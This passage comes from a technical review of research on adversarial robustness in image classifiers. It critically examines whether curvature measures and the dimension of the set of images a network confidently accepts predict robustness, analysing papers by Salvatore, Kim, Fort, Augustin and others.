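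| Average flatness | A larger rise in loss under random weight changes | −0.42 | −0.36 |
| Estimated sharpness | A larger rise in loss under the worst small weight change | 0.18 | −0.07 |
| Margin on attacked images | More confident correct answers under attack | 0.60 | 0.79 |

A τ of −0.40 means that the smoother network was the more robust one in about 70% of pairs. The two measures of curvature in weight space correlate with robustness in opposite directions. Networks that tolerated random weight changes tended to be more robust, but those that tolerated the worst changes tended to be slightly less so. We therefore cannot support N_eff by assuming that flatter networks are generally more robust.

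Kim and colleagues found a τ of 0.61 for another measure, based on how much random noise can be added to a network's weights before its error on attacked images rises by ten percentage points. They explain that this measure mainly separates robust from non-robust networks. A non-robust network already misclassifies nearly every attacked image, so noise can hardly raise its error. This is a real example of the two-cluster problem described above.

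Boundary thickness correlated strongly with the generalisation gap among networks trained with standard PGD adversarial training, but the correlation disappeared when the comparison included networks trained with TRADES and MART.

None of the measures Kim and colleagues tested gave an R² above 0.48 in linear regressions for robust accuracy, and they did not include N_eff. The 0.73 that Khachaturov and Mullins got for N_eff does not show that it is a better predictor, because it came from far fewer networks, with one architecture at a time and a different score. Both studies used the same training framework, so calculating N_eff for all 1,344 of Kim and colleagues' networks would be a natural way to compare it with the other measures.

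### Related measurements from 2026

A brief search turned up no direct replication or refutation of the N_eff result, but two papers from 2026 studied related measures of curvature.

*Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (Glowacki, 2026) compares two networks that classify particle jets. One was trained with an extra penalty for changing its answer when the observer's velocity changed. Both were about 94% accurate, but the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues, was 88% lower with the penalty. The penalised network also lost less performance when Glowacki added random noise to the particles' momenta.

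Glowacki treats the trace as an approximation to effective dimensionality, but the two can differ greatly. One eigenvalue of 100 and a hundred eigenvalues of 1 have the same trace, while N_eff at z = 1 is 0.99 for the single eigenvalue and 50 for the hundred. The penalty also trained the network directly to ignore certain changes in its input, which could explain the network's resistance to noise. Glowacki did not test adversarial attacks.

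In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied the curvature of the loss by changing the activation function, and measured robustness with AutoAttack. The Hessian contains a term proportional to the activation function's second derivative, so a function that bends more sharply can increase the curvature of the loss. They adversarially trained networks with adjustable activation functions on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 was highest when the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10, and fell on either side of that range. The root mean square of the Hessian's diagonal entries was lowest in the same range.

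This is closer to a causal test than a comparison of finished networks is, but the diagonal entries measure the amount of curvature rather than the number of curved directions. Yu and colleagues also trained only one network per setting. The activation function affects how the outputs curve as the image changes, so the gain in robustness could have come from smoothness around the images instead of flatness around the weights.

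## Comparisons across models: the dimension of the inputs a network accepts

Salvatore and colleagues count dimensions in pixel space instead of weight space. They argue that the images a network confidently assigns to any one class, such as "cat", spread over nearly every direction of pixel space, so every picture is close to one the network would classify as a cat. If this is why adversarial examples exist, networks should be more robust when the images they assign to each class occupy fewer dimensions.

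### Sampling the accepted images

A class's perceptual manifold here contains every image x for which p(c | x), the network's confidence in class c, is above 0.9. To sample this set, Salvatore and colleagues start from an image of uniform random noise. They move it along the gradient of ln p(c | x), clip the pixel values back into the allowed range, and repeat these two steps until the confidence passes 0.9. They collect a million samples, each from a different random start.

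The dimension of the samples is measured in two ways. The first is the participation ratio of their covariance matrix. The second uses μ, the distance from a sample to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest. On a set of intrinsic dimension d, the chance that μ exceeds t is t^(−d), so the median of μ is 2^(1/d), which is 1.035 for d = 20 and only 1.0014 for d = 500.

| Network | Input values | Participation ratio, accepted images | Participation ratio, natural images |
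|---|---|---|---|
| Standard wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | About 3,060 | About 10 |
| CLIP, 32 × 32 images, "a photo of a cat" | 3,072 | 2,650 | 10 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | Over 130,000 | About 20 |
| CLIP, 224 × 224 images | 150,528 | Over 135,000 | About 20 |

The nearest-neighbour estimate of dimension was at least 500 for the standard CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for natural images. The network's estimate kept rising with the logarithm of the sample size, so the true value is higher. Salvatore and colleagues call the gap "exponential misalignment". Because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, they infer that networks confidently accept exponentially many images that people would reject.

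CLIP has no fixed classes, so Salvatore and colleagues accepted an image if the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of a text prompt was at least 0.6. A string of random letters gave the same dimension as "a photo of a bedroom", so the measured dimension doesn't depend on whether the prompt means anything. The samples for both prompts looked like noise. The threshold is also unusually strict, because ordinary photographs score only about 0.3 against a simple prompt and white noise scores about 0.25. The set they compare with natural photographs probably contains hardly any natural photographs.

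### Spread is not volume

A network's confidence changes continuously with the pixels, so if an image has a confidence of 0.95, every sufficiently similar image has a confidence above 0.9. The set of images a network accepts therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions in the topological sense, whether or not the network is robust, just like the linear classifier's set of cat images in the earlier example. The participation ratio can still differ between networks because it measures how evenly the samples spread across directions.

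The participation ratio does not measure volume. Shrinking the cube of possible CIFAR-10 images to a hundredth of its width leaves its participation ratio at 3,072 but reduces its volume by a factor of 10⁶¹⁴⁴. No image can have a confidence above 0.9 in two classes at once, so the sets accepted for the ten classes do not overlap. They therefore occupy on average at most a tenth of image space each, although Salvatore and colleagues write that a set with about 3,000 dimensions fills nearly all of it.

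The comparison with people is also uneven, because it compares everything the network accepts with only a collection of photographs for humans. People still recognise a cat in a photograph with faint noise added, so the set of images they accept also has full topological dimension. Faint noise would barely raise the participation ratio of the photographs, but it could raise the nearest-neighbour estimate a lot, because that method is often highly sensitive to noise (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*).

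### The ellipsoid model

Salvatore and colleagues connect dimension with distance by modelling the accepted set as a filled d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional pixel space. The centre of the ellipsoid and the starting image are independent and uniformly random, so each coordinate of their difference has a variance of 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6.

In the D − d directions that the ellipsoid does not extend into, nothing shortens the distance, and these contribute (D − d)/6 to its expected square. In the other d directions, the starting image is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers the first part of that length. If R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's semi-axes, the expected squared distance is approximately

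(D − d)/6 + max( 0, √(d/6) − R )²

The simulations used ellipsoids in 3,072 dimensions with semi-axes between 6 and 30. When d was small, the squared distance was about 500, close to the 512 expected between two random points. When d was 3,072, it was about 50, whereas the formula gives about 11 because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere.

The fall depends on the ellipsoid's size. If R is zero, the two terms add up to D/6 for every d, so extra dimensions bring the set closer only if it also extends a long way along them. Salvatore and colleagues chose the semi-axes to match their estimate of the volume of the standard network's accepted set. But a full-dimensional ellipsoid with these semi-axes has more than 10²⁰⁰ times the volume of the pixel cube, which contains every possible image, so the real set must be far smaller than in the model.

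The distances are also too long to explain the usual attacks. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while a perturbation of 8/255 at every pixel has an ℓ2 length of 1.74.

A theorem by Shafahi and colleagues, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues discuss, links distance to volume more rigorously. It implies that if a region fills at least half of the pixel cube, the share of uniformly random images further than ε from it in ℓ2 distance is at most

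e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

For ε = 1 this is below 0.7%, regardless of the number of pixels. However, the theorem gives no guarantee for natural images if each class occupies a very thin part of pixel space, as the volume estimates described earlier suggest. Applying the theorem to a network would also require the volume of a region, which a participation ratio does not measure.

### Eighteen networks

The main evidence comes from Salvatore and colleagues, who compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70% at ℓ∞ radius 8/255. They estimated the dimension of the inputs each network accepts using the participation ratio and a nearest-neighbour method. Both estimates, averaged over the ten classes, fell as robust accuracy rose. For the most robust networks, the participation ratio was about 250 and the nearest-neighbour estimate about 150, both still far above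 the values for natural images.

Dimension varied widely between the classes of a single network. The table shows some of the values for three adversarially trained networks.

| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio of selected classes | Classes with recognisable samples |
|---|---|---|
| 43.21% | Dog 1,397, frog 3,016 | None |
| 60.04% | Horse 289, dog 307 | Horse, dog |
| 71.07% | Deer 80, dog 133, horse 140 | Deer, dog, horse |

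Recognisable animals appeared only in the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks. All the other samples looked like noise. Engstrom and colleagues produced recognisable images more readily by inversion, but they were trying to match a particular photograph each time, while the search here stops as soon as the confidence reaches 0.9.

The network in the first row is evidence against the strong form of the hypothesis, that robustness requires low dimension. It resists attack on 43% of images, yet its frog set has a participation ratio within 2% of the maximum.

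Salvatore and colleagues also measured the squared distance from the starting noise to the image the search reached. It was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets and approached zero for the highest-dimensional ones, as their hypothesis predicts. This is an upper limit on the squared distance to the nearest accepted image, because the search may miss a closer one.

The same comparison on ImageNet used nine classes, a confidence threshold of 0.8, and 13 networks, each with clean accuracy of at least 70%. As robust accuracy rose, the participation ratio again fell and the distance from noise grew. Samples from the lower-dimensional sets began to show textures and parts of objects.

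Both comparisons are observational, and the networks differ in architecture, training data and training method. Comparing classes within a single network would hold these constant. If the hypothesis is right, attacks on the 71% network should turn fewer pictures into deer than into classes with a higher-dimensional set. Salvatore and colleagues plot the dimension of each class, but only against the network's overall robust accuracy.

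### What the starting noise contributes

A fragile network can classify random noise as a cat after a very small change to the image. The search then stops almost where it started, so its million results are nearly unchanged noise images. Noise has a participation ratio close to the maximum, so these images do too, whatever the shape of the accepted set.

We can check this against the reported numbers. Chun and colleagues show that the usual estimate of the participation ratio is biased when the sample is finite. For N images of pure uniform noise with D values each, the expected estimate is about

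D / (1 + D/N)

With a million images, this gives 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet. Salvatore and colleagues report about 3,060 and over 130,000 for the standard networks, almost exactly what unaltered noise would give.

Their appendices contain further signs that the samples for standard networks resemble noise. The covariance eigenvalues of these samples cluster near 0.1, close to the variance of uniform noise, which is 1/12, or about 0.083. The samples also have nearly equal power at all spatial frequencies, like white noise, whereas in natural images power falls roughly as the inverse square of the frequency.

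Changing the starting images should therefore change the measured dimension, even though the network and its accepted set stay the same. Suppose each search on a fragile network started from a plain colour chosen at random. These images vary only in their red, green and blue levels, so if the search barely changed them, the participation ratio would be about 3. If the searches started from photographs instead, the ratio would be about as low as that of the photographs themselves.

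The same reasoning suggests why dimension and distance are so closely related across the 18 networks. Suppose, for simplicity, that the search adds a random movement to the noise that is spread evenly over 100 fixed directions and is independent of the starting image. If we ignore pixel clipping, the participation ratio depends on the size of the movement as follows.

| Average squared movement | Participation ratio of the results |
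|---|---|
| 1 | 3,071 |
| 10 | 2,948 |
| 100 | 918 |
| 500 | 219 |

Every row uses the same set of directions, and only the distance changes. A network that requires a longer search can therefore get a lower dimension automatically, so the two trends that Salvatore and colleagues report may be largely the same result measured in two ways.

The low values for robust networks reflect more than distance. If the movement were spread evenly over all 3,072 directions, the ratio would stay at 3,072 however long the search was, so the searches on robust networks must have moved images along a limited number of shared directions. This fits with the image-like gradients described earlier, which would add similar shapes to many starting images. But when Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions of the samples with those of natural images, the overlap was only slightly above chance, even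 for the most robust networks.

In one appendix, Salvatore and colleagues started searches for the truck class from photographs of other classes and compared the distances with those from random noise. Across networks, the two distances were strongly correlated, and the distance from photographs was slightly shorter. This answers the concern that distance from noise might be irrelevant to attacks on real images. The concern about dimension remains, because they did not report the participation ratio of the samples that started from photographs.

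The procedure also varied with robustness, since the search needed added noise or momentum to succeed on some networks, mostly the more robust ones. The search failed completely for one class in each of two networks. Salvatore and colleagues left out networks that mask their gradients because sampling them would have taken much more computation.

### The confidence threshold

A fixed confidence threshold of 0.9 is harder for some networks to reach than for others. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 robust networks from RobustBench with ordinarily trained versions of the same architectures and found that the robust ones were generally less confident, even on clean images. Salvatore and colleagues report that robust ImageNet networks typically have a confidence of 60% to 70% in their correct answers, while standard ones often exceed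 85%. The threshold of 0.8 is therefore above the usual confidence of a robust network and below that of many standard ones.

Halving all the class scores lowers a network's confidence without changing its robustness. With two classes, an image that had a confidence of 98.8% before the halving has 90% after it. A threshold of 0.9 would then select only the images that the original network had classified with at least 98.8% confidence. The search from noise would have to go further to reach them, which could also lower the measured dimension.

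Lower confidence could therefore produce part of the trend across the 18 networks. Salvatore and colleagues could test this by rescaling each network's scores until its average confidence matched its accuracy, or by setting a separate threshold for each network. If dimension still fell by a similar amount as robustness rose, lower confidence would explain little of the trend.

### An earlier study with the opposite result

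*What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022) measured the same kind of set by a different method and found that better networks had higher-dimensional sets. Fort and Ganguli worked on both papers, but the 2026 paper does not discuss the earlier one.

In D dimensions, random flat subspaces of dimensions d and n generally meet if d + n is at least D. In three dimensions, for example, a line and a plane usually meet, but two lines usually don't. Fort and colleagues used this to estimate the dimension of the set of images that a network assigns to a target class. They took a training image from another class, chose d random directions, and searched along only those directions for an image in the set. They increased d until the search typically reached 50% confidence in the target class. If this happened at d*, they estimated the dimension of the set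 as D − d*.

For a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, the estimated dimension of the accepted inputs was above 3,000 for all ten classes. The estimate rose with network width and training set size. Wide ResNets with higher-dimensional sets of accepted inputs were also more robust to Gaussian noise and to a standard set of image corruptions. Averaging the outputs of several networks, however, lowered the dimension even though it improved accuracy.

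These results rule out the general claim that a lower-dimensional accepted set makes a network more robust to every kind of change. They do not directly contradict the 2026 trend, because Fort and colleagues did not include adversarially trained networks or measure accuracy under attack, and earlier experiments on class selectivity showed that robustness to attacks and robustness to corruptions can change in opposite directions.

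Their estimate also depends on the set's distance from the starting image, because it measures how wide the set looks from there. A solid ball in pixel space has 3,072 dimensions, but if its radius is half the distance from the starting image to its centre, this method gives an estimate of only about 3,072/4, or 768. Moving the ball further away lowers the estimate further.

The two papers also give different dimensions for natural images. Fort and colleagues report a participation ratio of 260 ± 30 for the images of a CIFAR-10 class, about what Salvatore and colleagues found for the accepted sets of the most robust networks. If 260 were correct, those networks would match natural images by this measure. But Fort and colleagues also report that about 98 principal components account for 90% of the variance. The participation ratio can then be at most 98/0.9², or about 121, so the figure of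 260 cannot come from the usual formula. The more recent estimate of about 10 is compatible with the 98 components.

### Changing which images a network accepts

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, changed which inputs networks accept, though they did not measure dimension. One of the methods they tested, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), trains normally on images of the known classes. It also searches near each of a set of unrelated images for the perturbation that makes the network most confident, and trains the network to assign every class equal probability there. A simpler method, outlier exposure, trains for low confidence only on the unrelated images themselves. RATIO combines ACET with adversarial training.

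The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at ℓ2 radius 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3.5 for Restricted ImageNet. Augustin and colleagues rescaled the networks' scores before measuring confidence, so the last column can be compared across methods.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | Restricted ImageNet, attacked | Average confidence on unrelated images, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 62.0% |
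| Outlier exposure | 96.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% | 6.2% | 39.1% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 70.4% | 47.7% | 55.8% |
| RATIO | 91.1% | 73.3% | 49.2% | 31.9% |

On CIFAR-10, ACET achieved about three quarters of the robust accuracy of adversarial training without attacking any image from the ten classes. This is the best evidence that accepting too many unrelated inputs contributes to vulnerability. But the benefit nearly vanished on Restricted ImageNet, and outlier exposure halved the confidence on unrelated images without making the network robust at all. Adversarial training greatly increased robustness but lowered that confidence only slightly.

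ACET also makes the network's output nearly constant around a large collection of natural-looking images, and Augustin and colleagues suggest that this constancy carries over to images of the known classes. Its success on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from smoothness near realistic images rather than from a smaller accepted set.

The two explanations would be easier to separate if a network were trained normally on photographs and trained to have low confidence only around random noise. A search starting from noise would then have to move much further, and the measured dimension would probably fall. If small perturbations of photographs still fooled the network, the dimension of the accepted set could not determine its robustness, at least when that dimension is measured from noise.
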